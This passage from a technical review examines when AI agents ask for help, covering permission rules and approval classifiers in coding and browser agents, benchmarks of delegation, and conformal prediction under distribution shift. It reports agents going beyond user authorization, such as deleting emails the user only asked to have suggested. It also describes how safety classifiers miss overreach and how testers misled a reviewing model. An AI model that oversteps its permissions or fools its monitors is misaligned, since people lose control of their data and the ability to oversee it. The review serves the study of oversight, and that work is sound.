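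Much of the improvement came from better code. Training raised the score even when the budget was so loose that the penalty for asking questions stayed at zero. The trained model also scored about 7 points higher on problems where both versions asked exactly one question. Every problem had a faulty description, so the test can't show whether the model would avoid asking questions when a description was complete.

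In *Learning to Ask*, Kim, Li and Lee (2026) used a model's own success rate, instead of separately collected labels, to identify training problems that needed help from a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter model tried each problem 16 times alone, and the problem was labelled as needing help if the model succeeded 12 times or fewer. Before training, the model tended to ask for help more often on easier mathematics problems. Afterwards, it asked for help with 20% of the problems in a moderately hard set and 85% in a competition set. They kept a reward for matching the labels throughout training, because rewarding only correct answers can teach the model to ask too often. This method identifies problems that are too hard for the model, but would not detect when it needs to ask about a user's preference.

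Training with simulated users can also help real ones. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) removed details from full descriptions of images and rewarded a model for recovering them by asking questions. Some of the simulated users ran out of patience without warning. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model helped users match a reference image more closely than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time. Image requests suit this method because developers can start from a complete description and hide parts of it.

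## Fixed rules and uncertainty triggers in deployed agents

Training can teach a model when to ask, but companies that sell agents also write rules that stop the agent before certain actions, however confident the model is. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex and the browser agent in ChatGPT all combine such rules with questions that the model decides to ask.

### What makes current products stop

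Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, an undated page that covers Claude Code up to version 2.1.261, describes six modes that set what the agent may do without asking. Manual mode allows only reading, another mode also allows editing files and running common file commands in the project folder, and the most permissive mode allows nearly everything. Users can add rules that allow a particular command, block it, or make the agent ask first. Even in the most permissive mode, Claude Code still asks before a few actions, such as running a command that would delete the user's home directory.

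In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, decides on most actions the user would otherwise have to approve. Rules apply first, allowing reading and most editing in the project folder, and the classifier judges nearly everything else. If it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

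Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* distinguishes Claude Code's requests for permission to use a tool from its questions about the task. When a task has several valid approaches, the model can call a question tool, which Anthropic says offers the user multiple-choice options. This comes closest to an uncertainty trigger, but the model decides when to use it and there is no score to adjust. Auto mode also encourages the model to keep working without stopping for such questions, so a user who switches to it to avoid permission prompts will probably get fewer clarification requests too. A classifier that checks for danger can't tell the model which approach the user prefers.

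Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks for approval mainly when an action would cross a set boundary. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, an undated page that covers features released in April 2026, describes a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit what the agent can reach, and an approval policy, which sets when it must ask. By default, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands in the project folder without asking, but it asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. It always asks before using a connected app's tool if the app labels that tool as destructive. Users can choose a stricter policy, under which Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set, or the "never" setting, which removes the prompts. They can also send approval requests to a reviewing model.

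OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* (July 2026) sets broader categories for the browser agent, which should ask for confirmation before an action that is hard to undo or that creates a financial, legal or account commitment. The agent also pauses when it needs more information. It can send a business an enquiry through a public form, but it stops when a site requires sign-in or payment, and the user may have to take over.

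None of these triggers is a confidence score with a threshold, and they differ in how much judgement they need. An operating system can check whether a file is outside a folder, but a person or a model has to decide whether an enquiry to a business is hard to undo.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 3% of permission prompts, compared with 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. The low rejection rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless. The company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because it replaced one permission prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

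Testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this decline may be because people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so careful users may do better. Humans blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

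Users also avoid prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the most permissive mode. Rules that interrupt too often can therefore lead to less supervision than more selective rules would.

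Some of this change is a move to a different kind of supervision. In its February study, Anthropic found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The model asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though that doesn't show that it asked at the right moments.

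A reviewing model can remove nearly all the interruptions caused by manual approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval, but the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After those seven denials, Codex found a safer alternative four times and asked the user three times.

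The reviewer's 99% approval rate is higher than the users' 97%, so approval rates alone can't show whether anyone is checking properly. Tests on known dangerous actions are more informative. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. The miss rate is uncertain because there were so few cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the user as having consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

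### Why certainty is not permission

A confidence threshold can't detect missing consent if it measures how sure the agent is about something other than its permission to act. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the list, but also archives several threads and deletes some messages. All of them turn out to be unimportant, so even perfect calibration about which emails matter would not have made the agent ask. But Emily had asked only for suggestions, so the decision to archive or delete them was still hers.

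The agent could treat approval as another kind of uncertainty, estimating the probability that Emily would approve the deletion and asking when it is too low. This would help the agent attend to what she wants. But if it is 99% sure that she would approve, and a mistake is 20 times as bad as a question, then under the cost rule it deletes without asking. Emily then has no chance to change her mind, and she may have to answer for a decision she never made. Similarly, a company that requires a manager's signature on large payments still requires it when the clerk is certain that the manager would sign.

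Clear instructions can give permission in advance. If a user says "delete all promotional emails older than a year", the agent needs no further approval to delete those emails, but it may still need to ask whether a particular message counts as promotional. An agent can lack either permission or confidence while having the other, so a system that checks only one will miss some cases where it should ask.

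Zhang and colleagues tested how often agents go beyond what the user allowed. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks based on 44 real incidents. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three kinds of agent software, which gave 6,864 runs. Nothing in the test environment blocked the forbidden action, and the agent could always complete the task without it. A simulated user answered questions and refused proposals that exceeded the user's limits, but did not mention those limits unprompted.

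Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led to overstepping more often than malicious instructions planted in the environment (23.5% compared with 17.6%), so defences against attackers would not solve most of the problem.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Their odds of overstepping were 40% lower after adjusting for the model, agent software, reasoning effort and subject area. This is an association and may not be causal, because the agents chose when to ask, and more cautious runs may include both more questions and fewer oversteps. Even if asking caused the whole difference, making every agent ask would still leave a rate of about 14%, since an agent can ask about one thing and overstep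 on another.

### DelegationBench

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models change their decisions when the reason for asking changes. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. The main part of the test is 48 matched pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair differ in one of four features, with 12 pairs for each feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether someone can undo it, and whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the instruction is "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." The agent proposes moving a thumbnail image to the Trash, where it stays for 30 days, in one version and deleting it permanently in the other.

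Three computer science students labelled the scenarios. At least two agreed on 149 of the 156, but all three agreed on only 79. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was modest, at 0.437 for the four responses and 0.543 for the simpler choice between acting and not acting. When two students agreed, the third chose the same label 74% to 80% of the time, depending on the student, which is a rough estimate of the best score a model could be expected to reach. The majority labels included only eight requests for facts and one refusal, so the benchmark mostly measures the choice between acting and asking for permission.

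Ten models judged every scenario five times and matched the majority label in 50.6% to 73.4% of cases. After looking at the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that asks for a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases about missing information, asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule matched the annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models.

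The rule's decision changed in only nine of the 48 matched pairs, while the models' decisions moved in the intended direction in 45.8% to 70.8% of pairs. The comparison is not fair, because the rule's author could choose words that suited the scenarios. The result still shows that a system can score well on agreement while ignoring most of the differences that should matter. The best-scoring model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, had the same flaw on one feature, since raising the stakes did not change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs.

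Whether the user had requested the action mattered most. When the instruction no longer covered the action, every model's rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The students' votes for acting fell less, from 80.6% to 52.8%, and in eight of the 12 pairs most students still voted to act. The effects of reversibility and stakes varied widely between models, and visibility to others had almost no effect. Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else, so the results for those two features are less reliable.

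Pochampally also presented the same decisions in five equivalent formats. The share of cases in which GPT-OSS-20B chose to act varied by up to 52.5 percentage points across formats, compared with 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8.

The most important result for deployed agents came from 48 scenarios that the models both judged and carried out with simulated tools. When carrying them out, the models no longer saw a proposed action, so they had to work out what to do, and they could ask a question at any time. All ten models asked less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of its tool runs with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

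The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including the response format and the fact that the tool version never mentioned permission. The result does suggest one advantage of the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex. They decide whether a specific action should go ahead, which is closer to the setting where the models were more cautious.

The models had no such trouble when a written policy determined the answer. Pochampally tested three of them on such cases, and their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy when they should act and when they should ask) was 97.3% to 100%. Their few errors were all needless questions. The three models made no mistakes on 17 decisions adapted from τ-bench's retail tasks.

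In these short cases, the rule was always in the model's context, but in a long session it may not be. Anthropic warns that Claude Code can lose a limit the user stated in conversation when the software condenses earlier messages to save space. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule in the settings that blocks the action regardless of what remains in the model's context.

### Rules and uncertainty compared

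A fixed rule is more predictable than a model's own judgement. An owner who sets Codex to ask before using the network knows when it will ask, at least as long as software outside the model enforces the rule. A model's judgement varies even when the question stays the same. In DelegationBench, models gave the same answer all five times on 52.6% to 93.6% of scenarios, depending on the model. Trębacz and colleagues accept a similar loss of predictability in their reviewer because it can take context into account, but they warn that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands.

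Rules are also easier to audit. After an accident, an investigator can find the rule that allowed the action and change it. If the agent acted because it was 93% confident and the threshold was 90%, the investigator can tell from those numbers why it didn't ask for help, but not what it had overlooked. To learn whether the threshold was reasonable, the investigator would need the outcomes of many similar decisions.

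Unforeseen cases are harder for rules to handle, though this depends on the kind of rule. A list of dangerous commands fails when something is missing from it. For example, a rule that makes the agent ask before running the standard delete command doesn't catch a Python script that deletes the same files. At least seven releases up to version 2.1.261 added to Anthropic's default list of what the classifier should block. The latest addition covers links to public sharing services when the link's address itself contains the shared content, which few people would have thought to forbid in advance.

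A rule that requires the agent to ask about everything outside a list of safe actions avoids this problem but causes more interruptions, as with the 713 harmless requests in OpenAI's sample. An uncertainty trigger could in principle catch an unfamiliar case that nobody had listed, but only if the agent becomes less confident in such cases.

An overconfident agent acts when a confidence threshold should have made it ask, but a rule enforced by the operating system works the same way however confident the agent is. Having another model review the agent's actions only partly avoids the problem. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what its classifier reads, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. The company found that including them, together with the results of the agent's tools, made the classifier worse at spotting overreach. But the classifier can still be overconfident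 about what the user has agreed to.

How often a rule interrupts depends on what it covers. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. Requiring approval for each of these would stop an agent about eight times per 1,000 actions, compared with 72 for the sandbox boundary in OpenAI's sample. The samples differ, and a model estimated the 0.8% from individual actions, but the comparison suggests that narrower rules could remove most prompts. With an uncertainty trigger, the owner can set the number of interruptions directly by moving the threshold.

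### Deleting files under each trigger

Suppose a person tells an agent to clean up the generated files in their Downloads folder. The agent finds 100 candidates. It is 99% sure that each of 90 files was generated, and 70% sure about each of the other 10. If its confidence is calibrated, the person wants to keep about 0.9 files from the first group and 3 from the second. The disk is nearly full, so the agent plans to delete the candidates permanently.

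Under a rule that requires approval for permanent deletion, the agent sends one request listing all 100 files. Under a 90% confidence threshold, it asks which of the 10 doubtful files to keep and deletes the other 90 without approval. With both triggers, it first asks about the 10 files and then requests approval to delete the files the person did not choose to keep. In the table, the person is assumed to answer the question about the 10 files correctly, because it can't be approved with one click.

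| Trigger | Requests | Wanted files lost if the person checks the approval list | Wanted files lost if the person approves without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 1 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Confidence threshold | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0.9 |

The threshold protects against careless approval because it draws attention to the 10 files that need it. However, it doesn't protect against confident mistakes, as the rule does. If the agent were right about only 90% of the files it rated at 99%, the threshold alone would lose 9 wanted files, however attentive the person was. Under the rule, a careful person could still save them. The rule also lets the person decide whether to delete anything permanently, since they never mentioned permanent deletion.

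If the agent moved the files to the Trash instead, the rule would no longer apply, and the user could undo a mistake by restoring the file. If restoring a file took twice as long as answering a question about it, the cost rule would put the threshold at 50%, and the agent could move all 100 files without asking. It would need approval only to empty the Trash.

How current products would handle this task depends on their settings. With Downloads as its working folder, Claude Code could delete the files without asking in the mode that accepts edits automatically. In auto mode, the classifier's default rules block it from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Codex, working in another folder with its default settings, would ask before either deleting or renaming the files because Downloads is outside its boundary.

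An agent that needs both an answer and an approval should ask for them separately. Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" to questions that the models had asked during the tool runs. The models then took the action in 97.5% of cases after a simple permission request, 75.0% after a question that mixed permission with a request for information, and 33.3% after a question about timing. A person who answers "yes" to "Should I keep the 10 doubtful files, and may I delete the rest permanently?" may be answering only one of the two questions.

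## How distribution shift undermines help requests

An uncertainty trigger should catch situations that no one wrote a rule for, but developers set its threshold using cases collected beforehand. An agent needs the most help when its situation differs from those cases, and that difference can also distort the uncertainty scores used to trigger a request.

Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025, *INSIGHT*) measured this on a robot arm in a toy kitchen. They labelled each step of the arm's attempts at four tasks, such as putting corn in a pot, by whether the planned movement would bring the task closer to completion. They then trained a small network to predict which steps needed help, based on the uncertainty of the model controlling the arm. For comparison, they used conformal prediction to set a threshold on that model's entropy that should miss at most 20% of those steps. They tested both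 triggers on familiar layouts and again after moving the objects and adding new ones.

| | Familiar layouts | Changed layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that needed help | 27% | 43% |
| Steps at which the trained network asked | 27% | 25% |
| Share of needed requests that the network made | 78% | 43% |
| Steps at which the conformal trigger asked | 69% | 72% |
| Share of needed requests that the conformal trigger made | 82% | 75% |

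The rows for all steps are approximate because they are derived from the reported average accuracy, precision and recall. On the changed layouts, the need for help rose by more than half, but the network asked slightly less often than before. The conformal trigger caught more of the steps that needed help, mainly because it asked most of the time in both tests. It still did not meet its 20% limit on the changed layouts.

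### Four kinds of shift

New surroundings are the most familiar kind of shift. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, studied simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings. They calibrated the agents on routes in buildings the agents had trained in, scoring each route by its worst step, as KnowNo does. When the test routes came from the same pool as the calibration routes, the share of routes on which every prediction set contained the right move was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. In new buildings, that share fell below the target for five of the six combinations of agent and route collection. The agents were probably more confident in the right move in buildings they knew, so the calibrated threshold excluded it too often in new ones.

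In new buildings, the share of steps covered stayed above the target, but misses add up over a route. With a 90% target, one agent's sets contained the right move on 96.5% of steps. If misses were independent, the sets would contain the right move at every step on only 81% of six-step routes.

The instructions can change while the surroundings stay the same. Suppose a designer calibrates a kitchen robot on instructions that name an object and a place, and gets a threshold of 0.30. The owner then starts saying "do the same as yesterday". The model might give 0.85 to heating soup, because most instructions were about soup, and 0.08 to heating the rice the owner actually had. Only soup passes the threshold, so the robot heats it without asking. The damage from such shifts varies, though. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a language model on school mathematics problems and then tested it on other questions,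 including graduate-level science. Coverage stayed well above the theoretical worst case.

A new helper can also make an old threshold wrong. If an error is four times as bad as a request, and the helper is right 95% of the time, the robot should ask when its confidence is below 70%. If a house guest who is right 70% of the time takes over, the threshold should fall to 45%, but the robot can't tell this from anything in the kitchen. If it keeps the old threshold, it will also ask when its confidence is between 45% and 70%, where the guest is more likely to be right than the robot, but not by enough to justify the request.

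The agent's own actions cause the remaining kind of shift. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how an agent that learned from an expert's examples can make small deviations that lead it into situations the expert rarely or never met. For example, a robot that has spilled soup has to plan around a wet floor that appears in none of its calibration scenes. Asking for help can also cause this kind of shift. When one of Feliren and colleagues' agents asked a simulated helper whenever its prediction set contained more than eight moves, its success rate rose from 71.2% to 91.1%. But the answers led it to places it would not otherwise have reached, so the coverage guarantee does not apply to the assisted routes.

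Acting on a calibrated guarantee can cause a distribution shift that invalidates it. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers robots that use a conformal guarantee to set their safety margins. Changing the margins changes how the robots move, which changes the errors that the guarantee was meant to cover.

### How much of a guarantee survives

A distribution shift can reduce the coverage of conformal prediction by only a limited amount. The size of the shift is the total variation distance, d, between the distribution of the calibration examples and the distribution of the cases met in use. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

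Calibration fixes the threshold before a new instruction arrives. For any given threshold, "the prediction set contains the correct action" is an event with some probability c under calibration conditions. By the definition of d, its probability in use is at least c − d. Averaged over the random choice of calibration examples, c is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the target error rate, so

coverage in use ≥ 1 − ε − d.

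*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives a short proof along these lines. If the target is 90% and d is 0.2, the guarantee falls to 70%, so the robot may be wrong three times as often as the designer intended.

Coverage falls to that limit only in the worst case. Suppose the prediction set contains the correct action for 90 of 100 instructions, and the shift replaces 20 of the 100 with new ones that the robot always gets wrong. If the 20 are chosen at random, coverage falls to 72% on average. It falls to 70% only if the prediction set used to cover all 20. If the new instructions are easy, coverage can rise, as it did when CoFineLLM moved to a smaller grid.

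For a task with several steps, d measures the difference over the whole task, so small differences at each step add up. If the steps are independent and each differs by 0.02, d for a ten-step task can be as high as 1 − 0.98^10, or about 0.18.

The result also depends on what d compares. If a robot moves to a kitchen with different wallpaper, every camera image is new, so the distance between the old and new images is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. But if the robot recognizes bowls just as well there, its scores for the correct actions come from the same distribution as before and it loses no coverage. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) therefore measures the shift in the model's prediction errors, which gives a tighter bound than measuring the shift in the raw data.

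A shift can also greatly change the scores of correct actions without changing the images. Suppose a robot's first owner keeps leftovers and its second owner throws them out. The scene, the words "clear away the leftovers" and the model's confidence are the same, but the correct action is different. The robot cannot detect this from its scores, because it would need to know the correct action to calculate that action's score. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found the same problem in predictions about engines and air quality, and concluded that the most dangerous shift is one that the model's inputs do not reveal. Only labelled examples from the new conditions can expose such a shift.

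Correia and Louizos add that estimating d is impractical without a formula for the probabilities in both sources. So a designer can work out the effect of a shift of 0.2, but usually can't tell whether a particular home differs by 0.2 or 0.6.

### Familiar and unfamiliar crashes

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, tested a guarantee of this kind on a small simulated drone. Their method stores the drone's state, such as its position and speed, at the moment a person watching stops the flight or the drone hits something. In later flights, it raises an alert when the drone's state is close enough to a stored state, compared with its distance from states in safe flights. Conformal prediction sets the threshold. An alert can hand control to a person, so the method can trigger help requests. Its miss rate is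 the share of unsafe flights that produce no alert.

With N stored errors and a target miss rate of ε, the theorem gives

coverage ≥ 1 − ε − (N/(N + 1)) × (2d − d²).

The published inequality points the other way, which must be a misprint, since Feldman and colleagues use the result as a lower bound. The term d compares the states in which flights go wrong, so the bound does not weaken if a drone starts farther from the obstacles but crashes in the same ways.

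For 25 stored errors, a 90% target and d = 0.2, the theorem guarantees about 55%. The simpler argument guarantees 70%, and it also applies here because the alert region depends only on the stored errors. The theorem is looser because it follows from a general result whose proof swaps the new case with each of the old ones. Each of the two cases in a swap can differ with probability up to d, so the chance that at least one differs is up to 1 − (1 − d)², or 2d − d².

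In the experiment, the drone had to cross a room containing pillars that its controller did not know about. It tended to hit pillars in whichever half of the room, upper or lower, it started from. Feldman and colleagues built three warning systems from 25 crashes each, with a target miss rate of 5%. The share of training flights that started in the upper half was 0% for one system, 25% for another and 50% for the third. They then tested each system on five mixes of starting points.

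The two systems trained on both kinds of crash kept a miss rate near 5% on every mix. The miss rate of the system trained only on lower-half flights rose sharply as upper-half flights became more common. Changing how often known failures happened therefore did much less harm than adding a kind of failure missing from the data. The theorem does not separate these cases well. When the system trained on 25% upper-half flights faced only upper-half flights, d could be as high as 0.75, and the theorem would allow a miss rate of 95%.

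Feldman and colleagues also had the drone's controller steer around the region where the system would raise an alert. In 50 test flights, the collision rate fell from 52% to 32%. The remaining crashes tended to happen at the corners of the obstacles, outside that region, where the system could not warn of them. Steering around the region had changed the kinds of errors the controller made, so the old examples no longer represented them.

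### Confidently pursuing the wrong goal

An agent can also be skilled and confident in a new situation while trying to do the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) using CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

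In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help could fix this. The helper was a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, that chose the next move whenever the first agent asked. The researchers tried five triggers based on the first agent's action probabilities, including entropy and the probability of its most likely move. They set the thresholds on ordinary training levels and ran each trigger on 1,000 new levels.

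All five triggers improved on playing without help, even when the agent rarely asked. But most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already passed the coin. The agent rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was what had changed from training. At the same help rate per step, asking at random moments did significantly better than the triggers, probably because some random requests came early enough to help.

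The researchers then used an anomaly detector, a program that learns what ordinary observations look like and flags unusual ones. It barely beat the triggers based on action probabilities when applied to the game's images, and did about as well as asking for help at random when applied to the agent's internal representation of each image. The second version spread its requests over the whole level, but their timing had no apparent connection with the coin.

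In every training level, reaching the coin and running to the end earned the same reward, so training gave the agent no evidence against running to the end. When it meets a coin halfway, the next move towards the wall is as obvious as ever, so the agent gives that move a high probability. That probability reflects how sure the agent is about the way to the wall and includes no estimate of whether the wall is the right destination.

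An agent uncertain between the two goals would hesitate at the coin, since one goal means stopping there and the other means running on. Training normally produces a single policy that follows one of them. An ensemble might not help, because Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong goals when they repeated the training from different random starting points. In another of their tests, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. A person might ask whether the colour or the shape mattered, but the agent chose the gem 89% of the time.

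Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun, which supports the view that the agent had lacked evidence to tell the goals apart. But designers can add such levels only if they can create them before the agent is deployed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) relies on training in such levels and refers to Trinh and colleagues' work for cases where none are available.

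Trinh and colleagues conclude that their agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. To test how much better a trigger could do, they trained two more triggers on the new levels with the helper present, which would not be possible in real use. The trigger that received the game's image requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The trigger that received only the agent's internal representation did so 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to request help near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Both scored higher than the helper playing alone, so a trigger that did not represent the coin could still succeed when trained on the right levels.

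Langosco and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. Their agent's estimates of future reward were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. However, the agent missed the coin less often than one that could not see it would have, so the coin may have left a trace in the agent's network that was too weak for the triggers to use.

### Choosing a trigger before the tasks change

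The same four researchers, Danesh and colleagues, built YRC-Bench to study the problem more broadly. The novice masters its training tasks without access to the expert, which becomes available only in the test, when the tasks also change. For example, a maze may be larger, a game's levels may be harder, or the blocks on a table may be a different colour. The 19 environments are three grid mazes, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. The expert may cause a further shift by handing back control in a position that the novice would never have reached alone.

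This makes it hard to set a threshold in advance. On the training tasks the novice does well, so a designer who tunes the trigger there will find that it should almost never ask. Danesh and colleagues' solution is to rehearse the test with stand-ins:

| In the test | Stand-in before the test |
|---|---|
| The changed tasks | The training tasks |
| The novice, which struggles with the changed tasks | A weakened novice, trained in the same way on fewer tasks |
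| The expert | The real novice, which has mastered the training tasks |

The program tries a range of thresholds in this rehearsal and keeps the one with the best score. Ideally, the weakened novice scores as low on the training tasks as the real novice will on the changed ones. If the real novice earns 10 points on the training tasks and 2 on the changed tasks, the weakened novice should earn about 2 on the training tasks, though the researchers would accept anything up to 5. The designer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how badly the novice will do after the change.

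Rehearsing with a weakened novice has a limitation, which the CoinRun experiment illustrates. The novice fails because it has had too little practice, and it may be unsure of many of its moves. A fully trained agent with the wrong goal is sure of its moves even when it fails, so a confidence threshold tuned on the novice may be too low to make that agent ask for help.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods, training and testing more than 2,600 policies. No method did best in more than three of the 19 environments. Methods tuned with the rehearsal did best in 14 environments, and fixed rules, such as always using the expert, did best in the other five. Asking at random, at a rate tuned in the rehearsal, beat more elaborate methods in several environments. In ten environments, simple scores based on the novice's action probabilities significantly outperformed the kind of anomaly detector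 used in CoinRun.

These results cover only environments where the researchers could build a suitable weakened novice. They excluded environments where the novice's performance was too far from the limits they had set, and report that the rehearsal worked poorly in many of them.

Most methods fell well short of the near-best policy, which the researchers trained on the test tasks with the expert present. To find out why, they changed one part of the process at a time. Choosing the threshold under test conditions instead of in the rehearsal helped little, except in the games Bossfight and CoinRun (which here had harder levels rather than misplaced coins). Replacing the candidate triggers with neural networks trained on the test tasks greatly improved performance in ten environments.

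Danesh and colleagues conclude that the existing triggers are too simple, since most of them compare a single score with a threshold. But the neural networks also had practice with the changed tasks and the expert, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a more flexible trigger from that of practice. In 15 of the 19 environments, the networks did better when they received the raw observations as well as the novice's internal state or action probabilities. An agent trained only to complete tasks alone may therefore learn little that a trigger could use to detect when the agent needs help.

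## Keeping help requests reliable when conditions change

Several methods aim to keep a threshold for asking for help valid after a distribution shift. Each replaces the assumption that conditions stay the same with a different assumption, and most make the agent ask more often.

### Reweighting the calibration examples

A robot's new home may contain the same kinds of scene as its calibration set, but in different proportions. The designer can then count some examples more than others. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each example a weight, which is how common such a situation is in use divided by how common it was when the designer collected the examples. If wᵢ is the weight of example i and w is the weight of the new situation, example i gets the share

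pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w_N + w).

The cut-off is the smallest nonconformity score at which the shares, summed from the lowest score up, reach the target coverage. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the method with two groups, and the kitchen robot's 19 calibration scores can be split the same way. With a target error rate of 15%, those scores gave a cut-off of 0.70, so an option needed a probability of at least 0.30 to stay in the prediction set. Suppose 15 of the scores came from tidy counters and four (0.36, 0.58, 0.81 and 0.93) came from cluttered ones. Clutter occurs in 20% of scenes where the designer collected the examples and in 50% of scenes in the new home. Cluttered scenes are therefore 2.5 times as common in the new home and tidy ones 0.625 times as common, so each cluttered example should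 count four times as much as a tidy one.

If each tidy example has a weight of 1 and each cluttered one a weight of 4, the 19 examples have a total weight of 31. A new tidy scene raises the total to 32, and 85% of that is 27.2. Added up from the lowest score, the weights reach 27 at a score of 0.81 and 31 at 0.93, so the cut-off is 0.93, and it is the same for a new cluttered scene. An option now needs a probability of only 0.07 to qualify. If the model gives one option 0.88 and another 0.10, both qualify, and the robot asks for help when it would previously have acted.

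Reweighting can also reduce the number of questions because, as Angelopoulos and Bates explain, the cut-off falls when easy cases become more common. If every scene in the new home were tidy, the four cluttered examples would have zero weight and the cut-off would be 0.50.

A large shift leaves too few useful examples. Suppose 90% of scenes in the new home are cluttered, so that a cluttered example counts 36 times as much as a tidy one. A new cluttered scene then carries 18% of the total weight, leaving the calibration examples with 82%. Because they cannot reach 85%, the cut-off becomes infinite. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes this case. With an infinite cut-off, the robot keeps every option and always asks for help.

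Tibshirani and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of equally weighted examples that would be worth as much as the weighted ones:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

The 19 examples have an effective sample size of about 12 in the home with 50% clutter and about 5 in the home with 90% clutter. In the more cluttered home, the coverage from any one calibration set can therefore be much further from the average.

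The method assumes covariate shift, meaning the mix of situations changes but the right action in each situation does not. It can't help when a new owner throws out leftovers that the previous owner kept. It also needs calibration examples of every kind of scene the robot will meet, because it works by reweighting those examples.

The designer rarely knows the weights, but can estimate them without labelling anything in the new home. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell new situations from calibration ones. A situation with estimated probability c of being new gets the weight c/(1 − c). They tested this on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% with one. Reweighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

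Each of those cases had only five input measurements. A camera image has thousands, and if the new kitchen has different wallpaper, a classifier can tell every new image from every old one. The new image would then carry nearly all the weight, and the robot would always ask for help. A designer can avoid this by basing the weights on something simpler that accounts for the change, such as the amount of clutter.

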